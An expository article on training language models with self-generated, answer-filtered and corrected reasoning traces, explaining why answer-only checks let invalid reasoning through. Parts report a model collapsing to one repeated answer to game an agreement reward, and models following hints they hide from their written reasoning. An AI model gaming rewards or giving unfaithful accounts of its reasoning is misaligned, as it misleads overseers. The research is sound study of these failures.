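# Training language models to reason on self-generated and corrected traces, and how wrong reasoning gets learned

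## What it means to train a model on reasoning traces

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. It can answer an arithmetic problem straight away or write out some steps first. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought, a rationale or a reasoning trace. The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). When the researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt, the largest models of the time wrote their own steps and solved far more word problems.

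That method leaves the model unchanged. Developers have since turned to training, in which they collect traces and adjust the model's parameters until it produces similar ones unprompted. The traces may come from people, from another model or from the model in training. As *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) noted, "reasoning" here mostly means informal deduction, which uses steps in ordinary language to reach a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. It is hard to tell whether a trained model makes such deductions or writes text that resembles them, because most training methods check only the final answer.

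### A word problem and its trace

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built at OpenAI. One of its problems, slightly reworded, runs like this:

> Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get?
>
> *Trace:* 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. A dozen is 12, so that makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each.
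>
> *Answer:* 6

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and every answer is an integer, so a program can check it by matching strings. Many of the problems may now be in models' pretraining data, which could inflate recent scores.

Human contractors wrote the problems and solutions. Other contractors then solved each problem, and the team repaired or discarded any problem on which the final answers differed. In a second, smaller round, the answers still differed on 1.7% of problems. Both rounds compared only final answers, not individual steps, although later work often treats these human traces as the gold standard.

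The steps affect the score. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on the full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to output the answer directly, it solved 5.2%.

### What the loss contains

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given everything before it. Write *x* for the problem and *y* for the target text, which is the trace followed by the answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

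$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the *T* tokens of the target. The less probable a token is under the model, the more it adds to the sum, and a token with probability 1 adds nothing. Training averages this sum over many problems and adjusts the parameters to make the target tokens more likely.

The formula has no term for whether a step follows from the one before. Suppose the model has just read "8 × 12 =" in Beth's trace and gives the token "96" a probability of 0.9. That token adds −log 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss. If the trace instead has a slip and reads "98", to which the model gives a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is about 4.6, and the update makes "98" more likely after "8 × 12 =". The update is also stronger than it would be for "96". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical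 Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient on the target token's score as the token's probability minus one, which is −0.1 for "96" and −0.99 for "98". In a large dataset, correct examples of the same calculation will outweigh a single error, but not an error that recurs.

Training also gives every token the same weight, so the "so" in Beth's trace counts as much as the "96", although only the number can make the answer wrong. *Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* tested which tokens matter by replacing them one at a time and checking whether the final answer changed. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" had no effect, and only a small fraction of tokens changed the answer when replaced.

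Several methods therefore multiply each term of the sum by a weight. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them. One gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, another to tokens to which it assigns low probability. The paper's own method gives the most weight to target tokens that score moderately higher than the highest-scoring alternative. The gains can be large. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, one small model's accuracy rose from 40.0% with plain SFT to 67.0%. But all these weights are computed from the model's own confidence, so a wrong step gets the same weight as a right one when the model is equally confident in both.

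Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that minimising the loss over long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". The model may learn these structures if that is the easiest way to predict the text, but the loss formula does not require it, and they go on to list experiments that suggest otherwise.

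### Where the traces come from

Human-written solutions are the obvious training data, but there are too few of them. Wei and colleagues had already cited the cost of writing good rationales as a reason to prefer prompting. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) thought it infeasible to have people write rationales for every interesting kind of problem, so in *STaR* they had a model write its own.

A second reason is that human solutions look unlike the text a model would produce, and models seem to learn less from them. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) found that models gained more from model-written solutions than from human ones in competition mathematics and programming. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked at why. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on solutions to the MATH competition problems. The model reached 17% on the test set when trained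 on human solutions and 23% when trained on solutions by a larger Gemma model. The training loss also started lower on the model-written solutions, which suggests they were already closer to what the small model would have written.

That comparison alone could reflect a better author rather than a more familiar style. So Chandra and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the human solutions, and training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals. This comes close to isolating style, though a paraphrase may spell out steps that the human skipped. *Hint Tuning* (2026) similarly found that training a model on its own traces worked better than training it on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The paper's explanation is that the stronger model's notation and level of detail force the learner to change its style and improve its mathematics at the same time.

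A *self-generated trace* is a reasoning trace that developers sample from the model they are training or from an earlier version of it. They usually keep it only if its final answer matches the reference answer.

For problems the model cannot solve, developers can show it the answer and ask for a trace that arrives there. Zelikman and colleagues did this and then deleted the hint before training, so the trace appeared in the data as if the model had produced it unaided. The result is an *answer-conditioned trace*. The model writes the trace *r* from p(*r* | *x*, *a*), with the answer *a* in view, and is then trained on it as a target for p(*r* | *x*). The two distributions can differ a good deal. For example, a model told that Beth's guests get 6 cookies each can write "96 / 16 = 6" by working backwards from the 6, without deriving the 96.

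*TraceForge* (2026) fine-tuned a separate generator on 10,000 conversations to write a trace that ends at a given answer, in the style of a particular model family. A judge model then estimated how likely it was that each trace came from that family. Genuine traces averaged 0.66, and generated ones were fairly close at 0.54. The paper notes that this score measures how authentic a trace looks, not whether its reasoning is correct.

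A *corrected trace* either contains a mistake followed by its correction, as in "8 × 12 = 86. No, 8 × 12 is 96, so each person gets 6," or replaces the mistaken step with a correct one. Some developers give the model the reference answer and have it rewrite its own failed attempt, which makes the trace answer-conditioned as well. Others have a stronger model correct the attempt with as few changes as possible.

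*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls data *on-policy* when it comes from the model as it currently stands, the version that the next update will change. All other data is *off-policy*, including human solutions, another model's traces, and traces from an earlier version of the same model. A self-generated trace can therefore be off-policy. In the simplest recipe most of them are, because developers sample a large batch and train on it for many steps, and the model drifts away from the version that wrote it. An answer-conditioned trace is off-policy in another sense, because although the current model may have written it, it did so in response to a different prompt.

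The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data matters because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has only seen flawless solutions has not been trained to continue from its own mistakes. On-policy data includes those mistakes, while off-policy data can include solutions the model would never have reached. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) kept the SFT objective the same and changed only whether the traces were constantly resampled or came from a fixed dataset. The model trained on resampled traces learned to write shorter solutions without losing accuracy, whereas the one trained on the fixed dataset shortened its solutions only a little and lost much of its accuracy. Because the experiment was designed to shorten solutions, it doesn't show whether fresh data makes the reasoning steps sounder.

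### Four properties of a trace and its answer

Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 14.

A model can reach the correct answer through wrong steps. For example, it might calculate 3 × 8 − 10 by writing "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 14." Both equations are wrong, but the errors cancel. Cobbe and colleagues called such solutions false positives. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions from one large model and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence.

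In a *valid trace*, the steps derive the answer from the problem, as in "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 14." Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, ask that each step be correct under the rules of its domain and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Validity is a property of the text, so those two lines would be just as valid if the model had copied them from a book. To measure validity, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The *trace error rate* is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step.

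A *faithful trace* reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might memorise the baker problem and output 14 whatever comes before. It writes the valid trace above, but if someone changes the 24 to 25 and lets it continue, it still answers 14, although the altered trace leads to 15, so the trace is unfaithful. A trace can also be faithful but invalid. A model that really does add where it should multiply writes "3 + 8 = 11. 11 − 10 = 1" and answers 1, and if someone changes the 11 to 12, it answers 2. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information should travel from the prompt through the trace to the answer, with no shortcut around the trace. Real models do take shortcuts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt and never mentioned it in the trace, but also work suggesting that traces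 tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer.

Finally, a trace can be *useful*, meaning that the model gets more answers right with it than without it. A useful trace need not be readable. Suppose a model writes "tray 24 rolls of 3 the 8" and then correctly answers 14, but fails when it has to answer immediately. The string is worthless as a derivation, but it puts the 24 where the next steps of computation can use it. Extra length alone does not seem to be enough, at least in prompting. When Wei and colleagues had models output a row of dots instead of the steps, accuracy was about the same as without any steps.

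In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. For one model, they scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences of every training trace. It answered 75% of 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces, but none of the traces it wrote passed the check. Another model trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. Among its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. These percentages are weak evidence about large systems, but they show that a model can pair correct answers with invalid traces even when every training trace is valid.

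Of the four, accuracy is easy to measure and is almost always the main result reported. Chandra and colleagues say they relied on final answers because checking every trace by hand was impractical. When researchers have measured validity separately, it has not always improved along with accuracy. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, raised accuracy without reliably making the traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid.

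Yu and colleagues collect evidence for and against the claim that SFT teaches a model something new. In one experiment, ten training examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores, which suggests that the model learned a format. In others, fine-tuned models combined simple skills to solve more complex problems, or solved problems that the original model could not solve in many attempts. That last result, which is also measured by counting correct answers, is the most common argument that SFT teaches something new.

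## Sampling traces and keeping those that end in the right answer

The simplest way to collect self-generated traces is to have a model attempt many problems and discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. Zelikman and colleagues gave this idea its best-known early form with STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Their loop needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with reference answers but no solutions, and about ten problems with written-out solutions. One round has four steps:

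1. Put the ten worked examples in front of each problem and have the model write a trace and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the reference answer and discard the trace if they differ.
3. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the traces that remain.
4. Return to step 1, with the fine-tuned model now writing the traces.

The loop ends when accuracy stops rising, and nobody reads the traces at any point. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly state that the method relies on the assumption that traces leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones.

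They ran the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J solved 3.1% of the GSM8K test problems with worked examples in its prompt, 5.8% after fine-tuning on the answers alone for all the training problems, and 10.1% after 36 rounds of the loop. The final model from the loop had trained on traces for only 25% of the training problems. Newer models produce far more correct traces for the filter to keep. *LightReasoner* (2025) allowed one attempt at each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and kept between 4,000 and 7,000 correct traces, depending on the model.

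The model can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time. GPT-2, which is older and smaller than GPT-J, did not improve this way even on addition. GPT-J did learn to add, but it did poorly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Eventually a model solves no new training problems and stops improving, so Zelikman and colleagues also tried showing it the answers to the problems it had missed.

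The filter also works less well when answers are easy to guess. The loop raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, from 36.6% to 68.8%. But each question has five options, so a random guess passes the filter one time in five, whatever the trace contains. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions would let through many poor traces, and they leave how to filter out bad reasoning as an open problem.

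### The filter as reinforcement learning

STaR looks like a way of cleaning data, but it is close to a standard reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient. Suppose a model writes a trace *r* and an answer *â* for a problem *x* whose reference answer is *a*. It earns a reward of 1 if *â* = *a* and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward on the problem is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{r,\hat a} p_\theta(r,\hat a \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a = a]$$

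Training should change the parameters θ in the direction that raises *J*. Only the probability depends on θ, and the gradient of any probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat a)\sim p_\theta}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a = a]\;\nabla \log p_\theta(r,\hat a \mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so sampling can estimate it. A sample with a wrong answer is multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as discarding it. A sample with a right answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the same gradient that an SFT step on that trace follows. STaR departs from the formula by always taking the most probable next token, which makes the estimate less noisy but explores fewer traces. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of traces.

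The formula gives full credit to a trace that reaches the right answer by luck. For the baker problem, "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 14" gets the same reward as the valid solution. A failed attempt has no effect. Later algorithms do use failures. GRPO, which is used to train many current reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 samples are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6, which makes the wrong answers less likely. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) object to the plain filter because it leaves errors out of training.

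*Beyond Human Data* derived a similar loop, called ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. In the first half of each round, the target for training is the current model's own distribution over traces, restricted to those with the right answer:

$$q(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\theta}(r, a \mid x)}{p_{\theta}(a \mid x)}$$

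The second half fits the model to *q*. The denominator is the model's total probability of answering correctly, which is the same for every trace of a given problem, so dividing by it raises the probability of every correct trace by the same factor. If the model was four times as likely to write the valid baker solution as the lucky one, it would still be four times as likely after fitting *q* perfectly. The filter does not favour the valid trace, so any shift towards valid traces would have to come from generalisation. This could happen in practice, because sound steps recur across many problems and a particular lucky error may not.

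### How many samples, and which to keep

Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, makes a single pass and samples 100 traces per training problem, where STaR takes one. They first fine-tuned a model on GSM8K's human solutions, then sampled the traces from it and kept those with the right answer. They also ran the equations through Python and dropped any trace with a miscalculation, such as "3 × 8 = 26". Finally, they added the remaining traces to the human solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model afresh on both.

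The results for three sizes of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, show what the extra samples bought:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, human solutions only | With sampled traces added | Correct traces per problem | Distinct traces per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct traces, but training on them did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues think it had overfitted the training problems, so that its hundred attempts at each one mostly repeated a few solutions. They counted two traces as distinct if their lists of equations differed, even if one had 3 + 4 where the other had 4 + 3, so the count overstates the real variety. When they pooled traces from four models, the number of distinct traces rose to almost 13 per problem,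 and LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy. Keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy and lengthened training.

However, removing duplicates can give a wrong solution as much weight as a valid one. "3 + 8 = 11. 11 + 3 = 14" is nonsense as a solution to the baker problem, but its arithmetic and answer are right and its equations are new. If a model writes the valid solution fifty times and this one once, the training set ends up with one copy of each. Counting distinct equation lists doesn't distinguish a second valid method from a lucky accident.

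Easy problems yield a correct trace on nearly every attempt, so they dominate the data unless there is a limit on how many traces are kept per problem. *Beyond Human Data* sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming tasks, then kept at most ten per problem.

Results on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, appear to conflict. When Zelikman and colleagues raised it to 0.5 or 0.7 to get more traces, the resulting models were consistently worse. More of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning, and the written working for addition problems drifted into meaningless text. Yet Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and benefited, as did *Beyond Human Data*. The most likely explanation is that the later studies started with better models. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts reach the right answer by luck. If another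 3% reach it by sound steps, two in five of the kept traces are bad, but if 80% do, only about one in forty is.

Some recent systems also choose among the correct traces. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer weather questions by running code, keeps at most two per question. It prefers those with fewer execution errors, then those with fewer turns, then the shorter ones. It can still keep a trace in which the model makes a coding error and fixes it. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) devotes more of its sampling to difficult problems and keeps answers of medium length, because short ones may be incomplete and long ones redundant. These rules favor tidy traces, which may be more likely to contain valid reasoning but aren't guaranteed to.

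### When to restart and when to stop

Both STaR and ReST-EM restart training from the original pretrained model in every round and use the previous round's model only to write traces. *Beyond Human Data* tested the alternative of continuing to train the same model. The two approaches did about equally well on APPS, the source of the training problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Continued training apparently fitted the model more closely to the tasks it had trained on.

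More rounds can have the same effect. On MATH, Google's PaLM 2-L model reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so sampling new traces from an improved model helped slightly. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so it can't show when to stop. *Beyond Human Data* suggests that overfitting caused the drop on APPS, which has 2,342 training problems compared with 7,500 in MATH.

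In the same experiments, the researchers also measured Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of *K* sampled solutions has the right answer. ReST-EM raised it for every *K* they tried, but the gain was typically largest at *K* = 1. The biggest gains were on problems that the original model already solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Much of the improvement was therefore in how reliably the model solved problems it could already sometimes solve, as one would expect from training a model on its own successes.

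### The filter in current reasoning models

In STaR, the improvement came mainly from the filter. In the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, it usually comes from reinforcement learning. Developers use the filter before reinforcement learning to prepare the model, or afterward to carry the results into another round of fine-tuning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both uses. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and traces placed inside the right tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then sampled traces from R1-Zero on thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. It used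 another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite them in a more natural style, then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten traces.

After a first stage of reinforcement learning on that model, DeepSeek used the filter again on a much larger scale. It sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning samples in total. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where no simple rule could check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with the reference. The judging prompt mentions the reasoning process as well as the conclusion, so for some of these samples the check may have covered more than the answer. DeepSeek then fine-tuned on the reasoning samples and about 200,000 samples of other kinds, and followed this with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

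Most of the additional filtering and rewriting concerned how the traces read. DeepSeek says the vivid first-person style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects the company's engineering, not human-like intelligence, and acknowledges that this style may win unwarranted trust from users.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and Xiaomi's MiMo among those that followed the recipe. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 filtered samples to fine-tune much smaller models. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. The traces in that case came from a stronger teacher, and the term "rejection fine-tuning" has broadened to include this practice. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025)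 defines it with a teacher such as GPT-4 writing the traces. *iCoder-27B* (2026) uses a teacher only for coding tasks on which its base model shows no verified success, and keeps a trace only if the resulting program passes when run.

Filtering can also apply to problems. *Reflect to Inform* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, samples several attempts per problem before reinforcement learning and drops the problems that are out of reach or already mastered. This helps because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

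Newer reports disagree about how much the fine-tuning step adds. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trained models to reorder a list of recommendations so that the item a user chose came first. It sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the first that passed, which yielded a trace for 32% of the prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained nothing from the same procedure. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) skips fine-tuning on traces. When its developers fine-tuned a video model on an existing set of traces, the model's score on one benchmark fell from 67.1 to 64.0. Reinforcement learning then raised the score only to 64.3, compared with 71.2 when they started from the original model. They blame low-quality traces, so the result is little evidence against fine-tuning on traces that a model has written and a check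 has filtered.

DeepSeek has since changed the end of its pipeline. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist models, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own traces and learns from the probabilities that teacher models assign to each token. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, although the teachers still learned from outcomes.

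*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) drops the answer check entirely when training a model to reason over patients' records and images. Instead, a judge model scores how well each trace's stated argument connects the evidence to the conclusion, and a trace can pass without an exactly correct answer. The judge receives only text, so it can't check whether a finding cited in the trace appears in the image.

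### Training without an answer key

Every version of the loop that checks answers needs reference answers to check against. Zelikman and colleagues suggested having the model answer each question many times and using its most common answer in place of a reference answer. This tends to work because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use agreement with the majority answer as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each problem, the current model writes 32 solutions. Those that reach the majority answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. If 20 of the 32 attempts at Beth's cookie problem end in the correct answer, 6, those 20 get the reward. If most attempts leave out the conversion from dozens to cookies and end in 0.5, those wrong attempts get the reward instead.

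The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on recent competition questions outside those sets. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. When trained on two of the sets, the model matched the best result of reinforcement learning with true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it got 75% of the way to the final performance of training with true answers.

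On DAPO, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then began to fall, while the reward rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The same collapse happened on the MATH problems when they trained for longer. The reward measures only agreement between answers, so a model can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, and on hard problems this is easier to learn than the mathematics.

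Three remedies helped. The first was to track accuracy on a small labelled set to decide when to stop training; 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to take the majority answers once from the original model and hold them fixed. This made training stable at about the same accuracy, because giving the same answer to every problem no longer matches the labels. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, identified without labels by how strongly the model's answers agreed. This kept accuracy rising through three passes over the data. These remedies protect the accuracy of the final answer but do not reward a sound derivation of the majority answer over an unsound one.

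Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) address that gap in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*. They sampled answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and had OpenAI's o4-mini model judge the reasoning. The reasoning behind high-confidence answers was often wrong even when the answer was right. So they also measured confidence in each trace by asking the model that wrote it whether the reasoning was correct and recording the probability it gave to "true". They multiplied this by the model's confidence in the answer to get a score, and trained the model to prefer its higher-scoring outputs.

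With Llama 3.1 8B, training on confidence in the trace did better than training on majority votes on three of four benchmarks, by one to two percentage points, and did slightly worse on the hardest MATH problems. The difference was larger on Game of 24, a number puzzle that was not in the training data. The original model solved 7.2% of these puzzles, the model trained on majority votes 8.3%, and the model trained on confidence 18.8%.

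Jang and colleagues' most telling experiment used true answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original model answered 84.5% correctly, and o4-mini judged its reasoning acceptable 79.2% of the time. After training with a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy rose to 87.4%, but the share of acceptable reasoning fell to 73.6%. The model had started discussing every option at length, and it often made false statements about options it then rejected. When they added confidence in the trace to the reward, accuracy was 88.3% and the share of acceptable reasoning was 81.9%.

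That is direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can make the written reasoning worse, though it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, with another model as the judge. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy can also reinforce errors, because it trains the model on its own confidence, and a model can be confident in a false step.

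## How wrong reasoning passes a check on the answer

In Jang and colleagues' experiment on school science questions, rewarding a model for correct answers raised its accuracy but made its reasoning worse. This kind of reward can improve or worsen reasoning, depending on how often valid and invalid traces reach the right answer.

### What the filter does to a batch of traces

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's traces are valid. A valid trace ends in the right answer with probability α, and an invalid one with probability β. Out of all the traces, a share α*p* is valid and passes the check, and a share β(1 − *p*) is invalid and passes. After filtering, the valid share is

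$$p' = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + \beta(1-p)}$$

α can be below 1 even though a valid trace derives the correct answer. The model can miscopy its own result, the reference answer can be wrong, or the checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks and finds that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

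Let half the traces be valid and let α be 0.9. On a question with five options, guessing gives a β of 0.2. The filter then keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of all traces as valid ones and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 as invalid ones, so the valid share rises from 50% to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. Other values of β give very different results:

| How an invalid trace reaches the right answer | β | Valid share after filtering |
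|---|---|---|
| By luck, on a question with an open numerical answer | 0.02 | 98% |
| By guessing among five options | 0.2 | 82% |
| By a shortcut that works as often as sound reasoning | 0.9 | 50% |

When the shortcut is reliable, the filter still discards a tenth of the traces, but it discards the same fraction of valid and invalid ones, so the proportion of valid traces doesn't change.

If the table is right, an answer check should help most where answers are hard to guess. Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on its own traces. One version kept the traces with the right answer, and the other kept those whose steps drew on the facts the model used most often, even if the answer was wrong. The answer check did better on GSM8K, where answers are open (57.1% accuracy against 52.6%), and worse on CommonsenseQA, which has five options (72.3% against 76.8%). Both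 results fit the prediction. The result on StrategyQA does not, because the answer check came out slightly ahead there (81.4% against 80.2%) even though every answer is yes or no and guessing is easiest. How often the model uses a fact is also only a rough stand-in for whether a step is valid, so the experiment is weak support at best.

### Why repeated filtering levels off

The effect of the filter is simpler to follow in odds, meaning the number of valid traces for each invalid one:

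$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round of filtering and training multiplies the odds of valid reasoning by α/β, if the model reproduces the filtered mix and α and β stay the same. This ratio is 4.5 for the five-option question, so three rounds take even odds to 4.5 to 1, then about 20 to 1, then 91 to 1. The valid share rises from 50% to 82%, 95% and 99%.

Reinforcement learning behaves much the same way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. If the checker accepts good solutions more often than bad ones, the share of bad solutions shrinks towards zero. If it accepts both equally often, the share stays the same, and if it accepts bad ones more often, the share grows until bad solutions dominate. The size of the difference affects only how fast the share changes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter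 model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as their analysis predicted. Their bad solutions are faulty programs, but the same algebra applies to invalid traces, where the difference is α − β.

In practice β rises, because filtering removes the invalid traces that reach a wrong answer and keeps those that reach the right one. Suppose again that half the traces are valid, with α at 0.9. Of the invalid ones, four in five are blunders that reach the right answer 2% of the time, and one in five uses a shortcut that reaches it 90% of the time. The average β is 0.196, almost the same as for a five-way guess, and the first round again brings the valid share to 82%. By then nearly all the remaining invalid traces use the shortcut. The second round brings the valid share to only 83%, and it stays there in later rounds. With a constant β, the second round would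 have brought it to 95%.

Repeating the same training problems has a similar effect. If a model memorises a lucky solution to one problem, that solution passes the check every time. Further rounds can remove guessing only when the model guesses wrong on a new problem.

This may be why the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey seem to disagree about how much a faulty checker matters. Random checker errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or cause a collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first. A lucky slip in arithmetic is close to a random error, while a shortcut is something a model can learn to repeat.

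The filter can also lower the share of valid reasoning on some problems while raising it on average. Suppose four in five training problems ask for a number, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.02, and the rest ask for a general formula. On the formula problems, sound derivations often end in an unsimplified expression that the checker rejects, so α is 0.4. Guessing the formula from the first few cases gives a simplified answer that is right 60% of the time, so β is 0.6. Over all the problems, α averages 0.80 and β about 0.14, and one round raises the valid share from 50% to 85%. On the formula problems alone, the valid share falls from 50% to 40% after one round and to 23% after three.

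### A wrong count that comes to nine

Chandra and colleagues give an example from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's solutions to the MATH problems. A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The task is to count the possible programmes.

The answer is 9. There are ten ways to choose three more courses from the remaining five, and only one of them (history, art and Latin) has no mathematics. The model instead added up three cases:

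1. English, algebra and geometry, plus one of history, art and Latin: 3 ways.
2. English, algebra and another mathematics course, plus one of history, art and Latin: 3 ways.
3. English, geometry and another mathematics course, plus one of history, art and Latin: 3 ways.

In case 2 the other mathematics course can only be geometry, and in case 3 it can only be algebra, so all three cases describe the same three programmes. The model counted each one three times and missed the six programmes with only one mathematics course.

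A correct solution can also split the problem into three cases: both mathematics courses, algebra alone, and geometry alone. Each has 3 programmes, so the correct working also ends in 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Yuan and colleagues' extra filter, which runs a trace's equations through Python, would pass the wrong solution because its arithmetic is correct. Comparing every intermediate number with a reference solution might also miss the error, which can only be found by reading the words.

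*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives another case. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The model was asked for the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will find the counterfeit. It put the 1- and 2-gram coins on one side and the 3- and 5-gram coins on the other, and drew conclusions from which side was heavier. The two sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine, so its conclusions don't follow. It still answered 2, which is right. The answer to such a question is almost always a small whole number, so β is high even though the question is not multiple-choice.

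### How often it happens

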